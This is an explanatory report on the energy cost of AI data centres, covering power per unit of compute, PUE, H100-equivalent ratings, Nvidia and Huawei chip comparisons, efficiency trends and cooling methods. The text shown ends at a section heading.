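# The energy cost of AI data centres: power per unit of compute, electricity prices and grid connection across countries

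## How an AI data centre's energy cost is measured

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses thousands of computers with specialised chips for training and running AI models. The chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so the site also needs power for cooling. The energy cost depends on how much power the site needs for a given amount of computing and on the price of each unit of electricity. It also depends on how long the site waits for a grid connection, because the operator earns nothing from its expensive chips in the meantime.

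The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That total includes ordinary sites that host websites and company records. It grew by 17% over the year, while consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. The IEA projected at the time that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. By November 2026 it had raised that projection to about 1,000 TWh, double the current level, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

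The newer number comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Evans (2026) explains in the Carbon Brief article *IEA* that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but excludes pledges without firm policies behind them. Energy policy is probably not the largest uncertainty, though. The IEA also ties the pace of growth to investors' expectations and to shortages of memory chips and energy equipment.

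### Power, energy and where the meter sits

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A machine that draws one megawatt (MW, a million watts) for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours. Developers describe a data centre in megawatts because its power draw determines the size of its cables, transformers and chillers, but electricity is billed in megawatt-hours. Dividing energy by hours gives average power, so the 485 TWh of 2025, spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, is an average draw of about 55 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a single 1 GW site draws enough power to serve around a million US homes. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware and works out the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements.

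A data centre's power figure in megawatts is hard to interpret without knowing which equipment it covers. Each chip has a rated power on its data sheet. A server draws more than its chips are rated for because it also powers ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT power is the total draw of all servers, storage and network equipment. Facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment.

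These additions can more than double the power needed. For many servers, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.74 to get IT power, a ratio its *Methodology* bases on a recent Nvidia server design. *Estimation*, the notes to its database of chip clusters, uses 1.82 for the equipment around the chips, based on an Nvidia H100 server. At the 1.74 ratio, a thousand chips rated at one kilowatt each need about 1.74 MW of IT power, and another 20% for cooling and losses brings the site's draw to about 2.1 MW. Less than half of the electricity then reaches the chips, which is consistent with what *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports for AI data centres in general.

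Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by the power used by its IT equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead, and 1.2 means that each megawatt of IT power adds 0.2 MW of cooling and electrical losses. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. Operators usually report PUE as the ratio of total energy to IT energy over a period, typically a year. Epoch AI instead uses "peak PUE", the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT capacity, which tends to be slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

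The choice of boundary can change a headline number by a third or more without any change in the building. In 2025 Epoch AI put the capital cost of a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Its *Methodology* now gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. These are very nearly the same estimate, though they could be mistaken for a fall in prices. Epoch AI takes IT power to be 1.14 times server power, and facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14, and the result by 1.3, gives roughly the other two figures. A company's announcement of "a one-gigawatt data centre" is ambiguous in the same way if it doesn't name the boundary.

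### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

A site's power in megawatts also does not measure how much computing it can do. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the largest IT power of any known AI data centre, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has 946 MW but about a third more computing capacity, because the two sites hold different chips. The number of chips does not measure computing capacity either, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones.

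The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI adds up the rated speeds of all the chips at a site and divides by the H100's:

**H100e = total operations per second ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵**

This speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up eight binary digits. Epoch AI chose this format because, as far as it knows, most training runs for the leading models use it. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice this speed for the H100, 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a regular pattern. Most workloads cannot use the shortcut, so Epoch AI halves the figure.

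An H100e rating does not account for memory or network speed, which often determine how close to its peak a chip can run. It also suits training better than inference (running finished models for users), because inference is more likely to use 4-bit arithmetic. The rating therefore understates the value to an operator of a chip that is unusually fast at 4-bit arithmetic. H100e is still a much better unit for comparing sites across countries than the number of chips or megawatts.

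### The cost formula

With these units, the yearly energy cost of a thousand H100e is a single product:

**Yearly energy cost = IT power in MW × PUE × load factor × 8,760 hours × price per MWh**

IT power here means the power, in megawatts, that a thousand H100e need. The load factor is the site's average draw divided by the most it can draw. The electricity price is the delivered price, which covers energy, capacity, network charges and taxes.

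A data centre with 1 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 draws 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 MW at full load. With a load factor of 0.7, it draws 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 MW on average and uses about 7,360 MWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. At $80 per MWh, or 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $590,000. It would supply roughly 700 American households, based on Ostrovsky's average of 29 kilowatt-hours a day. One megawatt is a reasonable figure for a thousand H100e, since dividing IT power by computing capacity in Epoch AI's figures gives about 0.85 MW per thousand H100e at Colossus 2 and 1.27 MW at New Carlisle.

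Because the formula multiplies its terms, a given percentage change has the same effect whichever term it applies to. Chips that need 50% more power for the same computing cancel out the saving from electricity that costs a third less, since 2/3 × 1.5 = 1.

Some of the terms are less certain than others. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Across that range, the bill in the example runs from about $505,000 to $673,000. Raising the PUE from 1.2 to 1.4 would add about $98,000. Strictly, a load factor for the whole facility should be paired with the peak PUE. Using a yearly PUE instead makes the result slightly too low, but that error is small compared with the uncertainty in the load factor.

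IT power is harder to judge from outside. When Epoch AI does not know a site's chips, it estimates IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and it reckons that the result is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. This creates more uncertainty about a whole site's bill than any plausible PUE does. It matters less for the cost per thousand H100e, because where Epoch AI lacks a chip count it derives one from the IT power. An error in the power then carries over into the computing capacity and cancels when one is divided by the other. The resulting ratio depends on Epoch AI's judgement about which chips the site holds. It mostly reproduces figures from the chips' data sheets, so it should not count as a separate measurement of efficiency.

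The formula also works for larger totals, provided it accounts for what the power figure already includes. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would require about 30 GW, including servers, cooling and other infrastructure, so multiplying by PUE would count the cooling twice. With a load factor of 0.7, 30 GW comes to about 184 TWh a year, a little under two fifths of what all data centres used in 2025. Actual AI consumption that year was presumably lower, because chips sold late in the year take time to install.

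The formula does not capture how heavily the chips are used. It gives the cost of keeping a thousand H100e of capacity running, whatever they do. According to *From Chips to Grids*, by the European think tank interface, typical utilisation in clusters with several clients is often only 30 to 40%. Such a cluster can still have a load factor of 0.6 or 0.8, because cooling, networking and power conversion keep using energy while chips are idle. If two sites have the same capacity and the same bill, but one keeps its chips 35% busy and the other 70%, the first pays twice as much per calculation. Neither PUE nor total electricity use would show this difference.

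### Maximum draw, average draw and the wait for a connection

The site in the worked example can draw up to 1.2 MW and draws 0.84 MW on average. The network company has to provide lines and transformers for the full 1.2 MW, because the site may draw all of it with little warning. The IEA describes repeated swings in AI server load of more than half the rated capacity within a second. The electricity bill depends on the average draw, since the meter adds up megawatt-hours. The 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI covers have a combined maximum facility power of 19.6 GW, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. At 60 to 80% of capacity, they would draw about 12 to 16 GW on average.

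The division is not exact, because many tariffs also charge for peak demand or reserved capacity. Suppose such a charge came to $60,000 a year in the example. Spread over 7,360 MWh, it would add about $8 per MWh. If the site used half as much energy, the same charge would add about $16 per MWh. A low load factor therefore reduces the total bill but raises the delivered price per MWh.

The load factor also depends on which maximum is used to calculate it. Data centres fill up with servers gradually, and according to the IEA they often start with a larger grid connection than they need. A site with a 100 MW connection, equipment for 50 MW and an average draw of 35 MW has a load factor of 0.7 against its equipment and 0.35 against its connection. The energy bill is the same either way, but a grid planner who has reserved 100 MW for the site will see much of that capacity go unused.

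Load connection is the process of joining a large consumer of electricity, such as a data centre, to the grid. Generator interconnection is the separate process for power plants. Published totals sometimes combine the two. In *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, the IEA counts more than 2,500 GW of stalled projects in connection queues worldwide. This total includes renewables and storage as well as data centres and other large loads, so it doesn't show how long a data centre waits for a connection.

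The formula leaves out the cost of waiting for electricity, because a finished data centre without power has no energy bill even though it produces nothing. In Epoch AI's cost model, each megawatt of IT power comes with about $26 million of servers and network equipment and $12 million of buildings, land and utility works. The $590,000 of electricity in the example is about 2% of the price of the computing hardware. Ostrovsky infers that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. Ostrovsky also reports that grid connection points have been a bottleneck for AI companies, and that many now generate their own electricity on site, typically from natural gas.

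A company that expects a delay can postpone buying the chips or install them elsewhere, so its loss may be less than the full value of idle hardware. It still loses what the site would have earned, and its land and buildings may sit unused. The total loss depends on how much a month of computing is worth to the company and on the time to power, which is the interval between requesting electricity and the day the site can draw it.

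## How much power chips and racks need per unit of compute

A thousand H100e need roughly 0.8 to 2.1 MW of IT power, depending on whose equipment is used. Nvidia's Blackwell racks are near the bottom of that range, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, the most powerful Chinese system when it appeared in 2025, is at the top. The figures come from data sheets, estimates and meter readings, which don't always measure the same thing.

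### From the chip to the network

Epoch AI calculates how much power a data centre needs beyond its AI chips, using the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, and of the larger clusters that Nvidia designs around it. A server needs 53% more power than its AI chips alone. Equipment between servers, such as the switches that connect racks, adds 14% to the servers' power. At peak, cooling and electrical losses add about 40% to the combined total.

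| Layer | Power relative to the AI chips | Share of IT power | Share of facility power at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.00 | 57% | 41% |
| Rest of the server | 0.53 | 30% | 22% |
| Switches and other IT equipment | 0.21 | 12% | 9% |
| Cooling and electrical losses | 0.70 | none | 29% |

IT power includes some cooling, because the fans inside a server draw their power through the server's own supply. Liquid cooling moves part of that work to pumps and chillers outside the server. A liquid-cooled rack can therefore look slightly more efficient in IT power than an air-cooled one, though some of the difference reappears in PUE.

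To get from a data sheet to a figure for a thousand H100e, divide the IT power behind each chip by the chip's speed in H100e:

**MW per thousand H100e = IT power per chip in kW ÷ H100e per chip**

*Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, at 1,200 watts and 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100. One B300 therefore equals about 2.53 H100e, assuming that both chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Multiplying 1,200 watts by Epoch AI's ratio of 1.74 gives 2.09 kW of IT power per chip. Dividing that by 2.53 gives 0.83 kW per H100e, or 0.83 MW per thousand H100e.

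### Three systems compared

A figure for the whole system, where one exists, is better than an estimate based on a general multiplier. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) measured the power drawn by a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Nvidia rates this type of server at 10.2 kW. Training a language model drew a median of 7.92 kW, with the AI chips 93% busy. A stress test that ran both the AI chips and the ordinary processors at full load reached only 8.48 kW. The idle server drew 1.86 kW.

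*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) supplements measurements from one laboratory server with published readings from a commercial operator, including jobs spread over several servers. Even the heaviest training jobs averaged no more than 76% of the rated power, and estimates based on the rating were wrong by 27 to 37%. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses 8.5 kW as the maximum for an eight-chip H100 server and 7.3 kW as its average in training. Dividing by eight gives 1.06 MW per thousand H100e at maximum and 0.91 MW on average. The cost formula requires the maximum because its load factor already accounts for the lower average.

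The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 NVL72 rack needs 145 kW, including networking and storage, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Each of the rack's 72 chips performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 2.5 H100e, so the rack provides 180 H100e and needs 0.81 MW per thousand H100e. The chip-by-chip calculation for the B300 gave nearly the same result, but both calculations rely on Nvidia's specifications rather than measurements.

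Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, 12 for chips and four for switches. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) write in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that it draws 4.1 times as much power as a GB200 NVL72, which puts the system at about 600 kW. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.76 H100e. The whole system therefore provides about 292 H100e and needs 2.06 MW per thousand H100e.

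| System | Power | Computing capacity | MW per thousand H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-H100 server | 8.5 kW | 8 H100e | 1.06 | Measured maximum, without switches between servers |
| GB200 NVL72 | 145 kW | 180 H100e | 0.81 | Estimate, with networking |
| CloudMatrix 384 | about 600 kW | 292 H100e | 2.06 | Estimate, with networking |

The H100 figure is not strictly comparable with the other two, because it is a meter reading and excludes the network between servers. Using the H100 server's rated 10.2 kW and adding Epoch AI's 14% for networking gives 1.45 MW per thousand H100e. On that basis, the GB200 rack needs 44% less power than H100 servers for the same rated speed, compared with 24% less in the table. CloudMatrix needs about 1.4 times as much as the H100, compared with nearly twice as much in the table. Real GB200 and CloudMatrix systems may also draw less than their estimates,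 as the H100 server did, but no comparable meter readings are available to show by how much.

### Why published ratios differ

Published figures put CloudMatrix's power per unit of compute at 2.3, 2.5 or 2.6 times that of Nvidia's GB200 rack, and all three ratios come originally from SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware lists 559 kW and 300 quadrillion operations per second for CloudMatrix, or 1.87 watts per trillion operations per second. The GB200 rack needs 0.81 watts, so the ratio is 2.3. Patel and colleagues give a higher power figure for CloudMatrix, 4.1 times that of the GB200 rack, and using the same speed for CloudMatrix raises the ratio to 2.5.

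Their subtitle puts the ratio at 2.6. The open part of the article doesn't explain the difference, but it could come from the chip speed used. The total of 300 quadrillion operations per second is based on 780 trillion for each 910C. With Blablová and Rahman's figure of 752 trillion and the same power, the ratio is nearly 2.6.

These differences have little effect on the cost of energy. Using the lower power and higher speed gives 1.85 MW per thousand H100e, about a tenth less than 2.06 MW. The choice of measure matters more. Patel and colleagues put CloudMatrix's power disadvantage at only 1.9 times per unit of memory bandwidth (the rate at which chips read and write their memory) and 1.2 times per unit of memory capacity.

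### Where Huawei's extra power goes

Most of the gap comes from the chip. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C at 700 watts, which is 0.92 kW per H100e before counting any other equipment. The B300 needs 0.47 kW, so the chip accounts for a factor of about 1.9, and the rest of the system must account for a further factor of about 1.3. If the 700-watt figure is right, the AI chips use 45% of CloudMatrix's power, compared with 57% of IT power in Epoch AI's breakdown for Nvidia.

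The 910C is less efficient mainly because of how it is made. Smaller transistors generally need less energy to switch, and the 910C uses a 7-nanometre process, while the leading manufacturers have moved to newer ones. Most of its processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) came from Taiwan's TSMC, which sold them to another Chinese company without establishing that they would go to Huawei. US export controls now block that route and keep the most advanced manufacturing machines out of China. According to Epoch AI, the best process that China's SMIC runs in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation fits about 224 million. Density is only a rough guide to energy use, but both improve with the manufacturing process.

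Memory adds to the gap, partly because of how the gap is measured. The 910C uses an older type of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Each 910C reads 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for a Blackwell chip. But CloudMatrix has so many chips that its total memory is 3.6 times that of the Nvidia rack. Power per operation includes the electricity used by all this memory but doesn't account for its benefit to operators who need it.

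The links between chips also draw power. Nvidia's 72 chips sit in one rack, close enough for copper cables. Huawei's CloudMatrix does more work than one such rack, but it uses about five times as many chips. They don't fit in one rack, so the signals between them travel as light through optical fibre. Each end of a fibre needs a transceiver to convert between light and electrical signals. CloudMatrix has 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per chip, and they draw power, as do the switches in its four networking racks.

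According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia announced a similar system of 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because its optical links made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Google uses a different layout, connecting up to 9,216 of its Ironwood chips, the seventh generation of its tensor processing unit (TPU), in a three-dimensional grid with optical switches. Epoch AI considers this an economical way to build very large optical systems, although the chips lose more time to communication if the work is badly placed on the grid. Huawei instead gave all 384 chips full-speed access to one another, which makes them easier to program but takes more hardware.

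### What H100-equivalents leave out

The H100e rating assumes 8-bit arithmetic. The 910C has no built-in 8-bit floating-point format, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's and rates it at 0.76 H100e. That is fair for a job that runs at 16 bits on both chips. For a job that an H100 runs in 8-bit floating point, the 910C would have to run at 16 bits and would be worth only 0.38 of an H100. CloudMatrix would then need about 4.1 MW to match a thousand H100s. It would use about five times as much power per unit of compute as the GB200 rack, twice the ratio at 16 bits.

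The same problem affects comparisons between countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI systems, which it estimates make up 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. It takes each system's speed at the lowest precision its chips support, down to 8 bits, and divides by the H100's 8-bit speed to get H100 equivalents (H100e). In March 2025 the American systems came to 850,000 H100e and the Chinese ones to 110,000, a ratio of 7.7. In 16-bit speed the ratio was 4.8. Both comparisons cover the same machines, so the Chinese systems presumably contain a larger share of chips that gain little or nothing from 8-bit formats.

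The ranking changes again at 4 bits. Huawei's Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, performs 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, about half as many as the H100. Its speed doubles at 4 bits, but the H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the two chips are then about equal. Nvidia's B300 gains more than either, reaching 13.5 quadrillion operations per second, or 6.8 times the H100, although its rating is only about 2.5 H100e.

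Memory speed, rather than rated arithmetic speed, may limit a chip's output. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new word or word fragment. Suppose those parameters take up 50 gigabytes. An H100, which reads 3.3 terabytes per second, can read them at most 66 times a second, and a Blackwell chip, which reads 8 terabytes per second, at most 160 times. Operators can produce more output by serving many users with each read of the parameters, until arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

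If the conversion uses memory bandwidth instead of speed, the equivalent of a thousand H100s takes 0.83 MW with the GB200 rack, 1.06 MW with H100 servers and 1.61 MW with Huawei's CloudMatrix. CloudMatrix then needs 1.9 times as much power as the GB200, down from 2.5 times. The three systems rank in the same order on both measures, which gives some support to the basic comparison.

Chips with the same H100e rating can suit different work. The Ascend 950, for example, comes in two versions with the same processor and so the same rating. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory and suits the first stage of answering a request, when the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes per second, more than an H100, and suits the next stage, when the chip writes the answer.

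Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with faster memory and gets the same rating. The H20 is a chip Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's, so an H20 is worth at most about 0.16 H100e. Even if a server full of H20s drew half as much power as one full of H100s, a thousand H100e of H20s would need more than 3 MW. That is more than CloudMatrix needs for the same compute, so a Chinese site with Nvidia chips isn't necessarily an efficient one.

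### Rated speed and real work

Software adds to the uncertainty, and the evidence on the 910C is mixed. Tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it delivered about 60% of an H100's performance. At that rate, CloudMatrix needs 2.6 MW to do the work of a thousand H100s. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* cites higher throughput per chip on CloudMatrix than on the H100 for similar loads. If a 910C only matched an H100, CloudMatrix would need 1.56 MW for the same work.

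Both results may be right for the jobs concerned. Some large models consist of many small specialist networks and use only a few of them for each word. Epoch AI explains that Huawei's large systems are well suited to spreading these networks over hundreds of connected chips. Training is harder on Huawei's less mature software. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

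The output of Nvidia's chips also depends on software. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test of a GB300 NVL72 rack, the successor to the GB200, in which each chip produced 1,920 tokens (words or word fragments) per second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. The hardware and the speed seen by each user were the same. This nearly fivefold difference is larger than the gap in rated efficiency between CloudMatrix and the GB200.

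The amount of data processed at a time also affects how much energy a training job uses. In the Brookhaven tests, Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier twice on the same server. With 512 images processed at a time, training took more than 26 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours. With 4,096 at a time, the server drew more power but finished in about five hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours. In the slower run, the chips were busy 36% of the time, while the rest of the server kept drawing power.

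### Newer chips and Huawei's roadmap

TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C. If each has the full 384 chips, 1,000 systems draw a maximum of about 600 MW and provide about 290,000 H100e. GB200 racks would need about 235 MW for the same capacity.

In September 2026, Huawei brought forward its Ascend 960DT chip by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, according to 杨 (2026) in *2026华为全联接大会*, a report from the company's annual conference. The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027, the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. A system of 4,096 Ascend 960s is supposed to reach 8 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, or just under 2 quadrillion per chip. Each chip would then equal almost exactly one H100e, about five years after the H100 went on sale.

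| Huawei chip | Expected | H100e per chip | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | In use | 0.76 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | about 1 | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | about 2 | 14.4 TB/s |

The 960DT's bandwidth figure comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the figures for the 970 are Huawei's earlier targets, from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Huawei has since raised some targets. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that the 960PR's 4-bit speed will be double what Huawei had previously indicated. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, report a target of seven times the performance over two generations, up from the four times implied by the earlier plan.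 They attribute part of the increase to a design that favours lower-precision formats, so an 8-bit rating would not fully reflect it.

The 950 is newer than the 910C but has a lower H100e rating in the table. Huawei reduced the chip's two processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably because SMIC gets more working chips from a wafer when the dies are small. However, the 950 runs 8-bit jobs directly, so it is about a third faster than the 910C on those jobs.

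The power these chips will need is harder to estimate. Epoch AI expects the 950 and 960 to share a manufacturing process, and the likely process for the 970 packs transistors only about 20% more densely. Most of the planned speed increase therefore has to come from larger dies or more dies per chip, which draw more power. A chip that doubles its speed by doubling its silicon needs about as much power per H100e as before. Huawei's new systems should still save power by placing the optical converters beside the processor, which shortens the electrical path and reduces the energy lost in each link.

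Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the one available estimate for the 950DT, projects that a new building at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia will add 37,000 H100e for 135 MW of IT power. That is about 3.6 MW per thousand H100e, compared with 2.1 MW at the site today. The projection is for 2028 and rests on an assumed number of chips, and much of the increase reflects the 950's lower rating. At 4 bits, where the chip is twice as fast, the same building would need about 1.8 MW to match a thousand H100s.

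Nvidia has a more direct route because it can combine new designs with better manufacturing. Its Rubin chips, due in racks of 72 in the second half of 2026, raise memory bandwidth from 8 to 22 terabytes per second. Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, but dividing 0.81 MW by 5.4 would not give a reliable figure for Rubin's power per thousand H100e. Epoch AI puts Rubin at roughly 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, 2.6 times the B300. Even if Rubin drew no more power than a B300, its rated speed would explain only about half of the claimed gain. The rest presumably reflects a particular workload, better software or an older Blackwell chip as the baseline.

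### How fast efficiency improves

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the leading chips had doubled their 16-bit speed per watt about every two years. Pilz and colleagues found slightly slower progress for complete systems, including cooling. The efficiency of the leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025 (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). At that rate, a given amount of computing needs about 25% less power each year and half as much after 2.4 years. Nearly all of the gain came from new chips, since better cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5% a year.

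Nvidia's chips fit this trend closely. Rated power per thousand H100e fell from 1.45 MW for the H100 in 2022 to 0.81 MW for the GB200 generation in 2024, which is also a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, Huawei's disadvantage of about 2.5 times equals a little over three years of progress. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years in speed.

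More recent gains depend increasingly on low precision. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, the B300 performs slightly fewer 16-bit operations per watt than its predecessor, the B200, and its advantage is at 4 bits. A trend measured at 16 bits will miss such improvements, while Nvidia's figure of 5.4 times probably overstates the gain on 8- or 16-bit work.

Huawei hopes to get a larger improvement mainly from LogicFolding, a technique that stacks layers of processor circuitry so that signals travel shorter distances. Huawei reports that its first phone chip with this design uses 41% less power. AI chips are much larger and hotter, which makes stacking harder, and Epoch AI does not expect an Ascend chip with LogicFolding before 2030. Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser chips in 2028.

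## How cooling and electrical losses add to the load

Cooling and electrical losses add from about 7% to more than 40% to the power that a site's computers use. The low figure is for a modelled liquid-cooled design with very efficient electrical equipment, and the high figure is for a typical site in a hot, humid climate.

### From the substation to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data centre at high voltage, but the chips run at around one volt. Each conversion in between turns some of the electricity into heat. In the grid-connected sites that Newkirk and colleagues model, power crosses the campus at 34,500 volts, and transformers lower it to 480 volts at the data hall. It also passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries supply power during short outages. Power supplies in the servers then convert alternating current to direct current, and small regulators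 next to each chip lower the voltage again.

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) assumes that this chain loses 10% of the power in a large data centre. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) assumes much more efficient equipment, with a UPS that loses 1%, distribution that loses 0.5% and lighting that uses another 0.5%. The overhead for each megawatt of IT power is therefore roughly 100 kW under the first paper's assumptions and 20 kW under the second's. The losses also increase the electricity used for cooling, because the cooling system has to remove the heat they produce.

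PUE does not count all of these losses as overhead. A server's power supply counts as IT equipment, so the electricity it loses as heat is included in IT power. Newkirk and colleagues note that operators may put the backup batteries in a central room, beside the racks or inside the servers. Moving them into the servers can shift their losses from overhead to IT power, which improves the PUE without saving any electricity.

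### From the chip to the outside air

Masanet describes cooling systems with up to three loops. In the first, air or liquid passes through the rack and picks up heat from the chips. A heat exchanger transfers that heat to a second loop, usually of chilled water. A chiller then moves it to an outdoor loop, where a cooling tower or dry cooler releases it into the air. Fans and pumps circulate the air and liquid, and the chiller needs a compressor, as a refrigerator does.

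In an air-cooled hall, fans push cool air through the servers. Air carries little heat for its volume, so cooling gets harder as racks draw more power. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 130 kW for next-generation AI racks, nearly 19 times the 2021 level, which implies about 7 kW per rack then.

Direct liquid cooling pumps water or a water-glycol mixture through metal plates attached to the chips. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from a Chinese government research institute, describes air cooling as a necessary supplement in mainstream systems, because the plates don't cover every component. At a China Mobile site in Suzhou, liquid cooling cut the energy used for cooling by 50 to 60%, and the PUE fell to just under 1.25.

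Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. In some systems the liquid boils on the hot components and carries the heat away as vapour. According to 经济日报's *数据中心建设强化“算电协同”* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, the technology in a computer in Hefei that uses such a system can reach a PUE of 1.04 and fits four to five times as much power into a rack as air cooling. That PUE is a best case for the technology and probably not a yearly average for a whole site.

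The power needed for cooling depends as much on the outdoor equipment as on the racks. A chiller can make water colder than the outside air, but its compressor uses a lot of power. If the racks accept warmer water, the operator can bypass the chiller and cool the water with outside air. The industry calls this free cooling, although the fans and pumps still use power. Masanet's rule of thumb is that a dry cooler, which blows air over sealed pipes, can bring the liquid to within 5 °C of the outside temperature. Racks that take water at 45 °C then need no chiller until the air is hotter than 40 °C. An evaporative tower sprays water into the airstream or over the pipes, and the evaporation cools the liquid further than a dry cooler could.

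Zhang and colleagues simulated these systems in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. With evaporative towers, racks that accept water at 33 °C could run on free cooling for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone. Dry coolers needed racks that accept water at 49 °C. Nvidia's Rubin systems accept water at up to 45 °C, which would be warm enough for dry coolers to work on about 77% of the world's land.

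| Method | How it works | Rack density | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air cooling | Fans push cool air through servers | A few kW traditionally, strained at tens of kW | Above 1.8 at older Chinese sites, about 1.13 in an efficient model |
| Direct liquid cooling | Liquid flows through plates on the chips | 100 kW and more | 1.07 to 1.19 in models |
| Immersion | Servers sit in a non-conducting liquid | Four to five times that of air cooling | 1.04 at best |
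| Mechanical chiller | A compressor cools the water | Depends on the cooling inside the rack | Up to about 1.19 in models with liquid-cooled racks |
| Evaporative tower | Evaporating water removes heat | Depends on the cooling inside the rack | 1.07 to 1.18 in models, with a chiller as backup |
| Free cooling all year | Outside air removes heat without a chiller | Depends on the cooling inside the rack | 1.07 to 1.08 in models |

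The PUE of 1.13 for air cooling is a rough inference from Zhang and colleagues' results. They found that, at typical temperatures, liquid cooling used 25 to 56% less cooling energy than an efficient air-cooled system. Lowering the PUE from 1.13 to 1.08 reduces a site's electricity use by only about 4%, because cooling was already a small part of the total. Cutting the losses in the power chain from 10% to 2% would save more. At an old site with a PUE of 1.8, lowering it to 1.08 would save 40%.

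### Climate and the hottest day

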